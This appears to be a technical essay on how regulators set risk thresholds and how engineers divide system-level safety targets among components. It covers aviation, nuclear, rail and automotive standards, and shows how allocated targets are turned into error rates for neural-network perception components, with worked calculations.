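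Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that risk thresholds help spread safety resources consistently and prevent motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable. A company that has spent heavily on a product will find it easier to call a risk of 1 in 1,000 acceptable if it has never set a limit. They also consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to define the thresholds.

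Consistency doesn't require one number for every hazard. The US Environmental Protection Agency has repeatedly rejected a universal limit because the laws it enforces have different goals. Fish contains useful protein and PCBs were already everywhere, which is at least a reason to treat PCBs in fish differently from a drug that a farmer chooses to use. The FDA's figure of one in a million also has some independent support. In *Finkel, Johnson, and empirical elicitations of risk magnitudes*, Shrader-Frechette (2024) thinks Finkel and Johnson's surveys support it as a level below which a risk is too small to regulate.

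The FAA's rule shows both the value and the limits of good procedure. The FAA published its proposal, answered objections and promised to review the limit periodically. The space company Blue Origin asked for a limit of 1 in 1,000, citing risks that the government had accepted for some of its own missions. The FAA refused, arguing that the normal limit should be stricter than what a regulator may allow in unusual cases. But the FAA had been granting waivers from its old limit, so that limit was less strict in practice than it looked. Nine parties commented on the proposal, and only two of them were individuals. The other seven were companies.

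Risk thresholds differ from speed limits in two ways. Police can measure a car's speed, but a regulator usually has to rely on an estimate of risk, often one made by the company that wants approval. The range of plausible numbers is also much wider for risk. Few people would argue for a city speed limit below 20 km/h or above 80, but the risk levels suggested to the FDA differed by a factor of 5,000.

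### When the choice changes the decision

An arbitrary number does little harm unless equally defensible choices would reverse the decision based on it. A regulator can test this by varying the level, unit, scope and baseline within the range that good reasons support and checking whether the decision changes.

A launch with 5 expected casualties per million launches from each of the three hazards passes under the FAA's old limits and its new one, with or without rounding, so the FAA can approve it without settling which version is best. Launch C, with a total of 140 per million, passes only because of the rounding rule. The FAA should not approve it on that basis alone. It could ask for a better estimate, or require the company to reduce the risk until the launch passes without rounding.

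The test depends on what counts as equally defensible, and a company that wants approval will find a defence for any lax number. One safeguard is to consider only choices for which a regulator or standards body has published reasons, since the quality of the argument for each choice matters more than the number of choices. For the automated driving system that kills three people a year instead of 30, comparison with human drivers favours approval and ENFLI favours refusal. A more precise risk estimate would not resolve this, because the disagreement is about the baseline. If the system replaces human drivers, their record is the more relevant comparison and the two choices are not equally defensible. If many buyers would otherwise have driven themselves with good automatic brakes, the two choices are closer to equally defensible, and the regulator should choose the baseline before it sees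 the manufacturer's results.

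## How a system target is divided among components

A limit on deaths per hour for a whole car doesn't tell the engineers who design its brakes how often the brakes may fail. Engineers get from one figure to the other by allocation, which takes five steps:

1. Fix the top event, meaning the system failure that the limit covers, and the unit of the limit.
2. Draw the fault tree down to parts that somebody can design and test.
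3. Give each branch a budget, adding under OR gates and multiplying under AND gates (if the failures are independent) to stay within the limit above.
4. Estimate what each part will achieve, and check the total against the limit.
5. If the total is too high, improve a part, move some of the budget, change the design or restrict how people use the system. Then check again.

The European railway standard EN 50126-2, *Railway Applications* (2017), divides this work between the railway company and the equipment supplier. The railway company assesses the risk and sets requirements for each function, treating the equipment as a black box. The supplier then identifies causes of failure within the equipment and shows that the design meets the requirements. If the supplier discovers a new hazard, or needs a new operating rule or extra protection outside the equipment, the railway company has to revise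 its assessment.

Protection outside a component can greatly increase the failure rate the component is allowed. In one of the standard's examples, a driver brakes too late and the train passes a red signal, but separate equipment can still trigger an emergency stop. If that equipment works 99 times in 100, late braking can happen a hundred times as often as it could without the equipment, for the same number of collisions.

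### Aviation's one in a billion

American and European rules require any catastrophic failure condition on a large aeroplane to be "extremely improbable". A catastrophic condition is one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Regulators interpret "extremely improbable" as a probability of the order of 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) per flight hour.

The figure comes from Concorde. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces it to the British aviation authority's work on certifying the aircraft in the 1960s and to the general British requirements that followed. The calculation has three steps:

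- Severe accidents from all causes happened about once in a million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour.
- About 10% of them came from the aircraft's systems, which gives 10⁻⁷ per hour.
- An aircraft has up to 100 catastrophic failure conditions, and an equal share for each is 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

Each input is a round number, and the FAA describes the 10% share as a rough estimate. Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, a trade magazine article, starts from a different accident rate, about four per million hours in the 1970s. If systems caused 10% of those accidents, they caused four in ten million hours, and a target of one in ten million would be a fourfold improvement. In the official account, the same target only keeps new aircraft from being worse than old ones, much like the French railway rule GAMAB.

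The figure of 100 has the weakest basis. In its guidance on the same rule, published with *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) writes that it "was assumed, arbitrarily". The agency explains that regulators wanted such a number because otherwise nobody could tell whether an aircraft met the target of 10⁻⁷ until engineers had analysed all its systems together. With a fixed share of the target, the landing gear team can check its own work without waiting for the autopilot team.

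However, the total depends on the number of catastrophic failure conditions. An aircraft with 300, all exactly at the limit, would have three times the intended risk. The FAA also accepts a calculated result up to three times the limit, because data on component failures are imprecise. In practice, many conditions will be well below their limits, which lowers the total.

The size of the fleet matters too. Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 90 million hours in total. A failure condition at the limit then has about a 9% chance of occurring in the fleet, which fits the FAA's description of an event that nobody expects during the life of the type. But 100 such conditions would cause nine accidents on average.

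Besides the numerical target, regulators require that no single failure, however improbable, can cause a catastrophe. A manufacturer therefore can't meet the requirement by claiming that one critical part fails only once in a trillion hours. The FAA makes an exception for failures that any knowledgeable person would agree won't happen, but it doesn't accept probability calculations to support that judgement.

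In a worked example from the FAA, seven combinations of failures can each cause the same catastrophe on a flight of two and a half hours. Their probabilities add up to about 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ per flight, or 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is within the limit. Three of the combinations still break the rules because they depend too heavily on parts that can fail without anyone noticing. In the most likely of the three, a hidden fault arises at a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and up to 1,000 hours can pass between checks. The chance that the part has already failed can therefore reach 4 in 1,000, while the FAA allows 1 in 1,000. Checking every 250 hours would reduce the chance to that limit without a better part.

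The FAA states that its probability values are not accident-rate goals. It has kept them since Concorde because aircraft built with them, and with fail-safe design, have proved acceptably safe over decades of service. The derivation explains where 10⁻⁹ came from, but the FAA keeps it because of this service record, which a new technology does not have.

### From background risk to a damaged reactor core

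American nuclear regulators also wanted a figure that engineers could calculate, but they got it by moving back along the chain of events that leads to a death. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued its final policy on safety goals in 1986. The NRC uses two objectives to judge whether a plant meets them:

- For an average person near the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents.
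- For the population near the plant, the risk of fatal cancer from its operation should be at most 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

These objectives are hard to check directly, because the number of deaths depends on the wind, where people live and how fast they leave. EPRI, the research institute of the American electricity industry, explains that the NRC therefore added limits on two earlier events. Damage to the reactor core may happen at most once in 10,000 years of operation, which stands in for the cancer objective. A large release of radioactivity early in an accident may happen at most once in 100,000 years, which stands in for the objective on prompt deaths.

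To see how the figures connect, suppose that other accidents kill 5 in 10,000 people a year and cancer kills 20 in 10,000. The objectives then allow risks of 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million. A reactor exactly at both limits would meet them if

10⁻⁵ × P(prompt death of a neighbour, given a large early release) ≤ 5 × 10⁻⁷

10⁻⁴ × P(fatal cancer of a neighbour, given core damage) ≤ 2 × 10⁻⁶

The first probability can be as high as 5% and the second as high as 2%. According to EPRI, the NRC set the limits to leave some margin.

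The limit of 1 in 10,000 predates the policy it supports. In 1980, the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards proposed a goal of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for large-scale melting of the fuel, with a separate limit on the chance that a melt would lead to a large release. According to the NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the committee thought nobody could show with great confidence that melting was much rarer than this, because earthquakes, sabotage and multiple failures were so hard to analyse.

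With a single limit on releases, a designer could have spent less on the containment building by claiming that the fuel would almost never melt. Separate limits prevent this. They also limit core damage even when nothing is released, though this limit is not very strict. A country with 100 reactors, all at the limit, would have about one core damage accident a century.

### Four ways to divide the same budget

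Suppose an automated car has a budget of 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, or ten per billion hours, divided among perception, planning and braking. A dangerous failure of any one of these parts is enough to cause a crash, so an OR gate joins the three and their budgets must add up to ten.

Dividing the target equally among components is the simplest rule, and the British authority used it for aircraft. It suits cases where engineers know little about the components.

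Dividing a target by past failure rate gives each component the same share of failures it had in an earlier system. If perception failed 90 times per billion hours in that system, planning 8 times and braking twice, perception gets nine tenths of the new budget. If that budget is 10 failures per billion hours, every component has to become ten times as reliable. Under equal shares, perception would have to become 27 times as reliable, while braking could become less reliable.

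Engineers without failure records can instead divide the target according to each part's complexity, for example its number of functions. If perception has 60 functions, planning 30 and braking 10, a total budget of 10 is split into 6, 3 and 1.

Another way to divide the total is to find the split that costs least. Suppose reducing a part's failure rate to x per billion hours costs €36 million ÷ x for perception and €4 million ÷ x for each of the others. The total cost is lowest when a further small reduction would cost the same in every part. The budgets are then proportional to the square roots of 36, 4 and 4, which gives 6, 2 and 2 failures per billion hours.

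| Rule | Perception | Planning | Braking | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | €13.2 million |
| Past failure rate | 9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | €29 million |
| Complexity | 6 | 3 | 1 | €11.3 million |
| Cost of improvement | 6 | 2 | 2 | €10 million |

All four splits meet the limit, and so do infinitely many others. An AND gate also allows many splits. Two independent backup channels will both fail with probability 10⁻⁸ if each has a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, or if one has 10⁻³ and the other 10⁻⁵.

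If safety depends only on the total failure rate, the cost rule is the best of the four, because it leaves the most money for other precautions. But it requires a reliable estimate of what each improvement would cost, and suppliers who want an easy target have a reason to exaggerate that cost. The rule based on past failures needs only records, but meeting its targets costs almost three times as much in this example, mainly because the brakes may fail only once in five billion hours. It also assumes that the new parts resemble the old ones, which is doubtful when a neural network replaces a radar and a few hand-written rules. Dividing the target equally or by complexity requires the least information, so engineers may have to start with one of these methods and adjust the split once they know what each part can achieve.

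### Bands and hardware targets

Many industries sort budgets into safety integrity levels (SILs). These are the bands in IEC 61508, the general standard on which the railway standard builds:

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, continuous use | Failures per demand, occasional use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
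| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |

The level also determines how strictly a company must specify, review and test the part to prevent design mistakes. Railway engineers may assign SILs only to electronic functions.

SIL bands make the choice of allocation rule matter less. The perception budget falls within SIL 4 under all four rules above, so the perception developers would follow the same procedures whichever rule the engineers chose. But someone still has to add up the actual rates, because ten functions that each barely qualify for SIL 4 could together fail almost 10⁻⁷ times per hour.

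The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, has four levels, called ASILs, from A to D. Engineers choose the level for each hazard based on how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how easily the people involved could avoid the accident. For random hardware failures, the usual target is at most 10⁻⁸ per hour at level D and 10⁻⁷ per hour at levels B and C. Level A has no such target.

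*The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) argues that this system breaks down for very complex designs. When engineers divide a level A requirement among software elements, each element inherits level A. In theory, thousands of elements could each cause the accident, and the manufacturer could still claim level A for the whole. If 1,000 elements each caused the accident once in a billion hours, it would happen once in a million hours. Warg and colleagues say that the standard implicitly assumes a limited number of elements, and they prefer to add up the frequencies.

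### Budgets for each class of harm

Warg and colleagues also object to the way ISO 26262 builds its requirements from a list of hazards and driving situations. An automated car can meet a practically infinite number of situations, so nobody can show that the list is complete. The car also affects which situations it meets. For example, weak brakes are a hazard for a human driver who expects full braking power, but an automated system that detects weak brakes can slow down and keep a longer distance.

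They propose to start from outcomes. A quantitative risk norm sets a maximum frequency for each class of harm, such as light injuries, moderate injuries and deaths. It can also cover near misses, such as driving fast towards a pedestrian and stopping less than a metre away. Engineers then sort every possible incident into types that don't overlap and leave nothing out, and give each type its own maximum frequency. For every class of harm j, the contributions of all n incident types must stay below the limit:

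f(j, 1) + f(j, 2) + … + f(j, n) < limit(j)

where f(j, k) is how often incidents of type k cause harm of class j.

Take collisions with pedestrians and cyclists. In an illustration by Warg and colleagues, 70% of those below 10 km/h cause light injuries and 30% moderate ones. The other figures in this table are invented, and all are per billion hours:

| Incident type | Allowed frequency | Light injuries | Moderate injuries | Deaths |
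|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision below 10 km/h | 50 | 35 | 15 | 0 |
| Collision at 10 to 70 km/h | 20 | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Total | | 43 | 25 | 2 |
| Limit | | 50 | 20 | 3 |

This allocation fails because it allows too many moderate injuries. The engineers can fix it by cutting slow collisions from 50 to 30, which brings moderate injuries to 19, or by cutting faster collisions from 20 to 9, which brings them to 19.5. The second fix also prevents more than half the deaths, although the norm doesn't require that reduction.

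The budget covers every cause of an incident, whether a broken chip, a programming mistake or a camera that works poorly in fog. This makes it better suited to learned components than targets that count only random hardware failures. The method still needs good data on how often each type of collision injures or kills, and the limits have to come from society, customers and the state of the art.

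Warg and colleagues point out that a division of the risk budget can meet the overall norm and still be unethical. If engineers found it harder to avoid children than adults, they could assign the whole budget for deaths to collisions with children, which almost nobody would accept. Preventing this requires separate limits for different groups of victims, as it does with a positive risk balance. Warg and colleagues also expect controversy over stating openly how many deaths a manufacturer may cause per hour, but they argue that existing standards contain such numbers implicitly.

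In *A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems*, Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues (2026) use these limits on accidents, injuries and deaths to constrain how a car drives. The constraints change with the conditions and with what the car can do at that moment. They tested the idea in a simulation in which a pedestrian might step into the road while another car followed close behind. Braking harder protects the pedestrian but makes a rear-end collision more likely, so the car has to keep both risks within their limits.

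### A budget for motorway cut-ins

Fraunhofer's *Explainable Statistical Evaluation of an Automated Driving System Functionality* presents an example from 2024 by exida, a company that specialises in functional safety. It starts from German motorway accidents between 2014 and 2019. Assuming an average speed of 100 km/h, exida calculates 1.41 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, slightly above the European Commission's indicative limit for automated vehicles. It then deducts 10⁻⁸ per hour for random hardware failures, the usual target for ASIL D:

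1.41 × 10⁻⁷ − 0.10 × 10⁻⁷ = 1.31 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

The remainder has to cover everything the car might do wrong while its hardware is working. For one common situation, another vehicle cutting in ahead, exida sets an interim target of 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. That is about 15% of the remainder, but exida doesn't derive the share.

Deducting hardware failures first is sensible because engineers already have a standard target for them. The deduction cautiously treats every dangerous hardware failure as a death. But ISO 26262 applies its hardware target to each safety goal separately, while exida deducts it only once. Hardware failures in a car with five safety goals at level D could use up 5 × 10⁻⁸, more than a third of the original budget.

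exida then simulated cut-ins, using distributions based on experience because manufacturers hadn't released their fleet data. Across the full range of traffic conditions, the system came nowhere near the target, even with no faults. It met the target when exida restricted the conditions, for example by limiting how much slower the vehicle cutting in could be. exida therefore proposes that the car monitor the traffic around it and return responsibility to the driver when conditions become too difficult. This is the revision step again, and here the engineers meet the budget by restricting use.

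The result also depended on the design. exida found that a car could meet the target with separate control and protection systems that used different kinds of sensors. exida could not show this for designs in which both systems were likely to fail for the same reason, for example because all their sensors work poorly in low contrast.

### When two channels fail together

Engineers often meet a strict budget by using two channels, either of which can do the job alone. Suppose that each fails once in 10,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together once in 100 million demands:

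10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸

Now suppose that 1% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables the other channel too. Let p be the failure probability of one channel and β the shared fraction. Then

P(both fail) = β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

The first term is 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶, and the second is about 10⁻⁸. Both channels therefore fail together about once in a million demands, a hundred times the rate calculated by assuming that they fail independently.

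| Shared fraction of failures | Probability that both channels fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 million |
| 0.01% | 1 in 50 million |
| 1% | 1 in 1 million |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 |

A third channel would hardly help if the same causes disabled it too, because the shared term would stay at 10⁻⁶. Making the channels more reliable does help, but the requirement for each is much stricter. If the budget for the pair is 10⁻⁸ and 1% of failures are shared, each channel may fail only about once in a million demands instead of once in 10,000.

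A fault tree can include shared causes as a separate branch with its own budget, but only if the analyst has thought of them. Experience with nuclear plants suggests that shared causes are hard to anticipate. In 1990 the NRC reported that years of operation and analysis had revealed common-cause failures and links between systems that its 1975 risk study had recognised less well.

The FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, and it does not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe. Manufacturers therefore look for shared causes by examining equipment installed close together, studying outside events such as bird strikes, burst tyres and leaking fluids, and checking for mistakes in specification, manufacture and maintenance that could affect several components at once.

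Even after such a search, the budget for each channel depends heavily on the estimate of β. If engineers assume that 1% of failures are shared and the true figure is 10%, the pair will fail ten times as often as they planned, even though each channel meets its limit.

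## From an allocated target to the error rate of a neural network

After allocation, the developers of a learned component might receive a limit such as 2 missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations. They can't train a network to that figure directly, because they measure how often it is wrong about a single image. To convert one figure into the other, engineers need to know how errors combine across images or sensors. Two published examples of this conversion are for an aircraft sign detector and BMW's traffic-jam system. In both, the result depends heavily on whether the errors are independent.

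### Twelve images of one sign

The first case is Pai's warning system for "No Entry" signs, which uses images from a camera on the aircraft. The pilots also look for the signs, so a missed warning counts as a minor failure and the target is fairly lax. Pai takes the target from an earlier study of the system by Dmitriev and colleagues, who started with 4 in 10,000 per flight and halved it because they expected an average flight to pass two signs.

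An aircraft taxiing at 30 knots covers about 46 metres in the three seconds a pilot takes to react, and another 20 metres while braking. If the camera must find the sign from at most 85 metres away, that leaves the system roughly 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to confirm the sign. In that time the network examines 12 images. The system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of them, in any order, so it misses the sign if the network fails in seven or more.

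Let p be the probability that the network misses the sign in one image. If p is the same for every image and the misses are independent, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution:

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i = 7 to 12

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 12 images are the misses. For a miss rate of 10% per image, the sum looks like this:

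| Images missed | Ways it can happen | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 792 | 4.68 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 8 | 495 | 0.32 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 9 or more | 299 | 0.02 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Total | 1,586 | 5.02 × 10⁻⁵ |

If the network overlooks a sign in 10% of images, the system would miss about 5 signs in 100,000, a quarter of what the target allows. The rate is this low because the network finds the sign in almost 11 of the 12 images on average, and the system needs only six. The system would just meet the target at a miss rate of 12.4% per image, which Pai treats as the tolerable limit. He sets the requirement at 10% to leave a margin.

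The limit also depends on the confirmation rule. By the same formula, requiring seven detections would lower the tolerable miss rate to about 8%, and requiring five would raise it to about 17%. But requiring fewer detections produces more false alarms. If the network wrongly detected a sign in 10% of images without one, a set of 12 such images would trigger a false alarm about once in 1,850 times under the six-detection rule and once in 230 under the five-detection rule. Pai's calculation covers only missed signs, and he concedes that leaving out false detections makes his requirements too optimistic.

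Dmitriev and colleagues had used the Poisson distribution and allowed a miss rate of 19% with five detections. The binomial formula gives that combination a failure probability of about 4 in 10,000, twice the target.

Next, the developers have to measure the miss rate, and a test on a sample of images gives only an estimate. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance that a sample average is far from the true average. The number of samples needed is

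n ≥ ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²)

where ε is the largest acceptable error in the estimate and δ is the chance of a larger one. Pai sets ε at 1.2 percentage points, half the gap between 10% and 12.4%, and δ at 1 in 1,000. This gives 26,393 independent samples. If the network misses the sign in 10% of them, its true miss rate is almost certainly below 11.2% and so within the limit.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution, which makes it pessimistic. Pai mentions the normal approximation as an alternative, which would require only about 6,800 samples with his figures. With either method, the samples must be independent and representative of real use. Twelve images from each of 2,200 approaches would be enough images in total, but too few of them would be independent.

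### A sign missed in every image

Consider a network that finds almost every sign in every image. One sign in 1,000 is so faded that the network misses it in all 12. This table compares it with the network that misses 10% of images at random:

| Pattern of misses | Miss rate per image | Signs missed |
|---|---|---|
| Spread at random | 10% | 5 in 100,000 |
| All on one sign in 1,000 | 0.1% | 100 in 100,000 |
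| Target | | 20 in 100,000 |

The second network makes a hundredth as many errors per image, but its failure rate is five times the target. It can't improve on the other 999 signs, because it already finds them all. It would also pass the test on 26,393 independent images, with about 26 misses where the requirement allows over 2,600. If errors in the 12 images always occurred together, as with the dark coat in the opening example, the limit per image would equal the target, 2 in 10,000.

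Errors of this kind are likely because all 12 images show the same paint in the same light in just over a second, and the network has no memory of earlier images that might help it correct an error.

Pai knows that the images are not independent and assumes independence only to set requirements. He argues that a real network's behaviour lies somewhere between always right and always wrong, and that random errors do too. He concludes that requirements based on random errors describe the worst performance that is still tolerable. To verify the system, engineers must then test it on real, correlated sequences of images and check all ten of his requirements, including the original limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000 and the 10% miss rate.

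The method still works because of that last point, since a test against the original limit would reveal the problem with faded signs if it included enough of them. But the 10% figure is not the tolerable worst case, because the second network in the table is well inside it and still fails. A safe system doesn't have to meet it either. A network might miss every sign in the first five images, while the aircraft is far away, and find it in the remaining seven. Its miss rate would be 42% per image, but it would never miss a sign. Developers can use the figure as a first goal, but the safety argument has to be based on missed signs rather than missed images.

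### Three sensors and a vote

Werling and colleagues apply similar reasoning to separate sensors instead of successive images. In their example, a car has a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of the three detect one. It therefore still responds correctly when only one sensor misses a pedestrian or detects one who isn't there.

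The engineers record 1,000 representative encounters with pedestrians. One sensor misses none of them, another misses one, and the remaining sensor misses two. A record of no misses in 1,000 doesn't show that a sensor never fails, so Werling and colleagues use a more cautious estimate:

p = (misses + 1) ÷ (encounters + 2)

This is a Bayesian estimate, which combines the data with a starting assumption. Here the assumption is that every failure probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely before the test. The three sensors get 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If they fail independently, the probability that at least two miss the same pedestrian is

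p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

or about 1.1 in 100,000. The simple proportions of 0, 1 and 2 in 1,000 would have given 2 in a million, less than a fifth as much.

Engineers who tested only the complete car, without using knowledge of its design, would need about 100,000 stops without a failure to reach the same estimate. The vote therefore cuts the data needed by a factor of 100. This saving is the main attraction of the approach, but it comes from the assumption of independence. A thousand encounters provide almost no direct evidence about joint failures that happen once in 100,000.

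Even a probability of 1.1 in 100,000 may not be low enough. In another of their examples, a stopped vehicle partly blocks the lane. The car meets this situation once every 50 hours, always crashes if it doesn't react, and kills someone in one crash out of ten. If the engineers allow 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour for this situation, the car may fail to react with a probability of at most

10⁻⁹ ÷ (0.02 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷

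or 5 in 10 million. The vote would exceed that 22 times over. By the same method, each sensor would need about 2,450 encounters without a miss, whereas a test of the complete car would take about two million. Werling and colleagues consider two million infeasible, even on a test track.

### What the sensors have in common

BMW's framework assumes independence only as a starting point. Werling and colleagues note that radar and lidar can both have difficulty distinguishing a stationary object from its background. Rain shortens the distance at which the car detects an obstacle and makes the road slippery, so late detection tends to coincide with a long braking distance.

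Tests can easily miss a rare shared cause of failure. If something blinds two sensors in 1 encounter out of 10,000, it will cause most of the vote's failures, yet a test of 1,000 encounters has a 90% chance of including no such case.

The framework deals with shared causes partly through design. The three sensors work on different physical principles, and their neural networks learn from separate datasets. The traffic-jam system in the examples does not operate in rain, so it must hand control back to the driver when rain starts.

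For the causes that remain, the engineers estimate each sensor's performance separately under each condition. To see why, suppose each of three sensors misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 overall, but all the misses happen in heavy spray from lorries, which is present in 1% of encounters. In spray, each sensor then misses 1 pedestrian in 10.

- Ignoring the spray, the vote seems to fail in about 3 encounters per million.
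- In spray, it fails with a probability of 3 × 0.1² − 2 × 0.1³ = 0.028. Since spray is present in 1% of encounters, the overall figure is 280 per million.

The second calculation still treats the sensors as independent, but only within spray, where that is more plausible. It needs enough data from spray, and only about ten of 1,000 ordinary encounters would occur in spray. Werling and colleagues therefore recreate rare situations on a test track.

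They recommend varying several conditions at once to find out which ones matter. They illustrate this with simulated data on how far away a sensor can detect the stopped vehicle. Changing one condition at a time over 100 runs showed that the stopped vehicle's sideways position and the car's speed mattered. Testing all combinations of four conditions took 96 runs and also revealed an effect of the stopped vehicle's angle, which was stronger at higher speed. They keep even a weak influence in the model if it affects more than one sensor.

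The results go into a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Each item has a probability distribution that depends on the items pointing to it. A computer then draws random encounters from the network, starting with the causes, and calculates how many end in injury. For the partly blocked lane, 100,000 simulated encounters gave a probability of severe or fatal injury of 5.6 in 100,000. At one encounter every 50 hours, that is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ injuries per hour, over seven times the rate for human drivers across all situations.

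The simulation also showed that at higher speeds all three sensors detected the obstacle late and the car needed more room to stop. Because speed was a shared cause, the engineers could reduce the risk by limiting speed as well as by improving the sensors. In the example, they limit how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane, since these obstructions happen when that lane is congested.

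This handles dependence much better than simple multiplication does, but it covers only causes that somebody has thought of and tested. Werling and colleagues acknowledge that engineers can reduce common influences but not eliminate them, and that it is hard to estimate how strongly rare failures are linked. They also leave programming errors out of their probabilities and address them through the development process. BMW monitors its cars after release to catch problems that the model does not cover.

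### Permitted misses at each distance

BMW's calculation mostly works upwards, from the measured performance of sensors to the risk of injury. *Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) works downwards in two stages, starting from an acceptable risk of 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is based on American accident rates. (SOTIF, short for "safety of the intended functionality", is the car industry's term for safety from the limits of a system that has no fault.)

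The first stage sets limits for the perception system as a whole. Because misses matter more at close range, Yu and colleagues divide the road into bands of 25 metres. From recorded motorway traffic and simulated braking, they estimate how likely a miss in each band is to lead to a collision. The limits must then satisfy

Σ (rate of misses in the band) × P(dangerous situation, given a miss in the band) ≤ acceptable risk

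after adjusting the acceptable risk for the chance that the situation gets out of control and causes harm. They call this a Bayesian model because it links conditional probabilities, each of which gives the chance of one event if another has happened. Many sets of limits would satisfy the inequality, and they choose the set that needs the least test driving to confirm. These are some of the limits for misses that last one second:

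| Distance to the vehicle ahead | Permitted misses per hour | About one miss in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 25 m | 5.08 × 10⁻⁶ | 197,000 hours |
| 25 to 50 m | 5.87 × 10⁻⁶ | 170,000 hours |
| 75 to 100 m | 8.23 × 10⁻⁵ | 12,000 hours |
| 175 to 200 m | 1.56 × 10⁻³ | 640 hours |

The permitted rate is about 300 times higher in the farthest band than in the nearest. A single limit for all distances would be too lax near the car or needlessly strict far from it.

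Some of the other limits depend on a debatable choice about which collisions are acceptable. Yu and colleagues also calculate how far the perception system may misjudge a vehicle's position. They treat a collision at a speed difference of up to 50 km/h as acceptable, so they allow an error of 17 metres in a gap of about 109 metres. A stricter standard would reduce the permitted error.

### Sharing a requirement by Shapley values

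The second stage divides the limit for the perception system between the camera and the lidar. Their contributions are hard to separate because software combines what they detect. Yu and colleagues use Shapley values, a game theory method for sharing a joint reward among players. A player's Shapley value is the average amount the player adds across all the orders in which the players could join.

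For example, suppose a system misses 100 vehicles in a test. It would miss 80 with a perfect camera, 50 with a perfect lidar, and 20 with both. Perfecting the camera prevents 20 misses if engineers do it first and 30 if they do it after perfecting the lidar, so the camera's Shapley value is the average, 25. Perfecting the lidar prevents 50 misses if they do it first and 60 if they do it second, so its value is 55. The two values add up to the 80 misses that perfecting both sensors would prevent.

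The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of inputs, so Yu and colleagues estimate the values by fitting a weighted linear model. They applied this method to a program that tracks vehicles using both sensors. The six inputs were each sensor's accuracy, miss rate and false-detection rate. They replaced increasing shares of the sensors' real output with correct answers and recorded how the program's errors changed.

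The lidar's miss rate affected the program's miss rate nearly eight times as strongly as the camera's did. Yu and colleagues then looked for the least demanding set of requirements that would meet the limit for vehicles 25 to 50 metres ahead. In their result, the camera can have a miss rate of 9.67%, but the lidar only 3.49%. Both can have false-detection rates of about 70%, because false detections hardly affect the number of misses. A usable specification would therefore need a separate limit on false detections.

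A development team can use the method to find where improvement is likely to help most, even if nobody can write down how the tracking program works. The method is much less convincing as a way to reach a limit of about 6 in a million. The published Shapley values have five decimal places, so rounding one value can shift the predicted miss rate by almost as much as the limit itself.

The final check is also inconclusive, because it compares rates in different units. Yu and colleagues report 1.38 misses per 10,000 images and conclude that the system meets its requirement of 5.87 misses per million hours. At ten images a second, their result would mean about five missed images an hour. A single missed image is less serious than a miss lasting a second, so comparing the two rates requires a model of how misses cluster, which again raises the question of independence.

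Averages also understate the value of a backup. If the lidar sees nearly every car, the camera adds little on average and gets a loose requirement. But the camera may be the only protection on the rare occasions when the lidar fails. Yu and colleagues say that future work could examine joint failures of the two sensors, and they expect it might show that their requirements are too strict. If the sensors tend to fail together, the requirements could instead be too loose.

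### A step that the car standards leave out

Werling and colleagues looked at three of the car industry's standards and found that none explains how to get from a limit on deaths to an error rate.

ISO 26262 calls for engineers to resolve every error they identify. That doesn't work for a pedestrian detector, because some misses will remain however much developers improve it. ISO 21448 covers harm from a system that works as built but isn't good enough, such as a camera that misses a pedestrian in fog. For cars that let the driver look away, it suggests breaking the vehicle's risk limit down into performance targets for components. According to Werling and colleagues, the standard "stays vague on how to accomplish that" and barely mentions the statistical methods required.

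ISO/PAS 8800, the industry's guidance on AI in vehicles, assumes that engineers have already used the other two standards to set the AI component's permitted error rates. Developers need those rates to follow ISO/PAS 8800, but the standards don't explain how to derive them.

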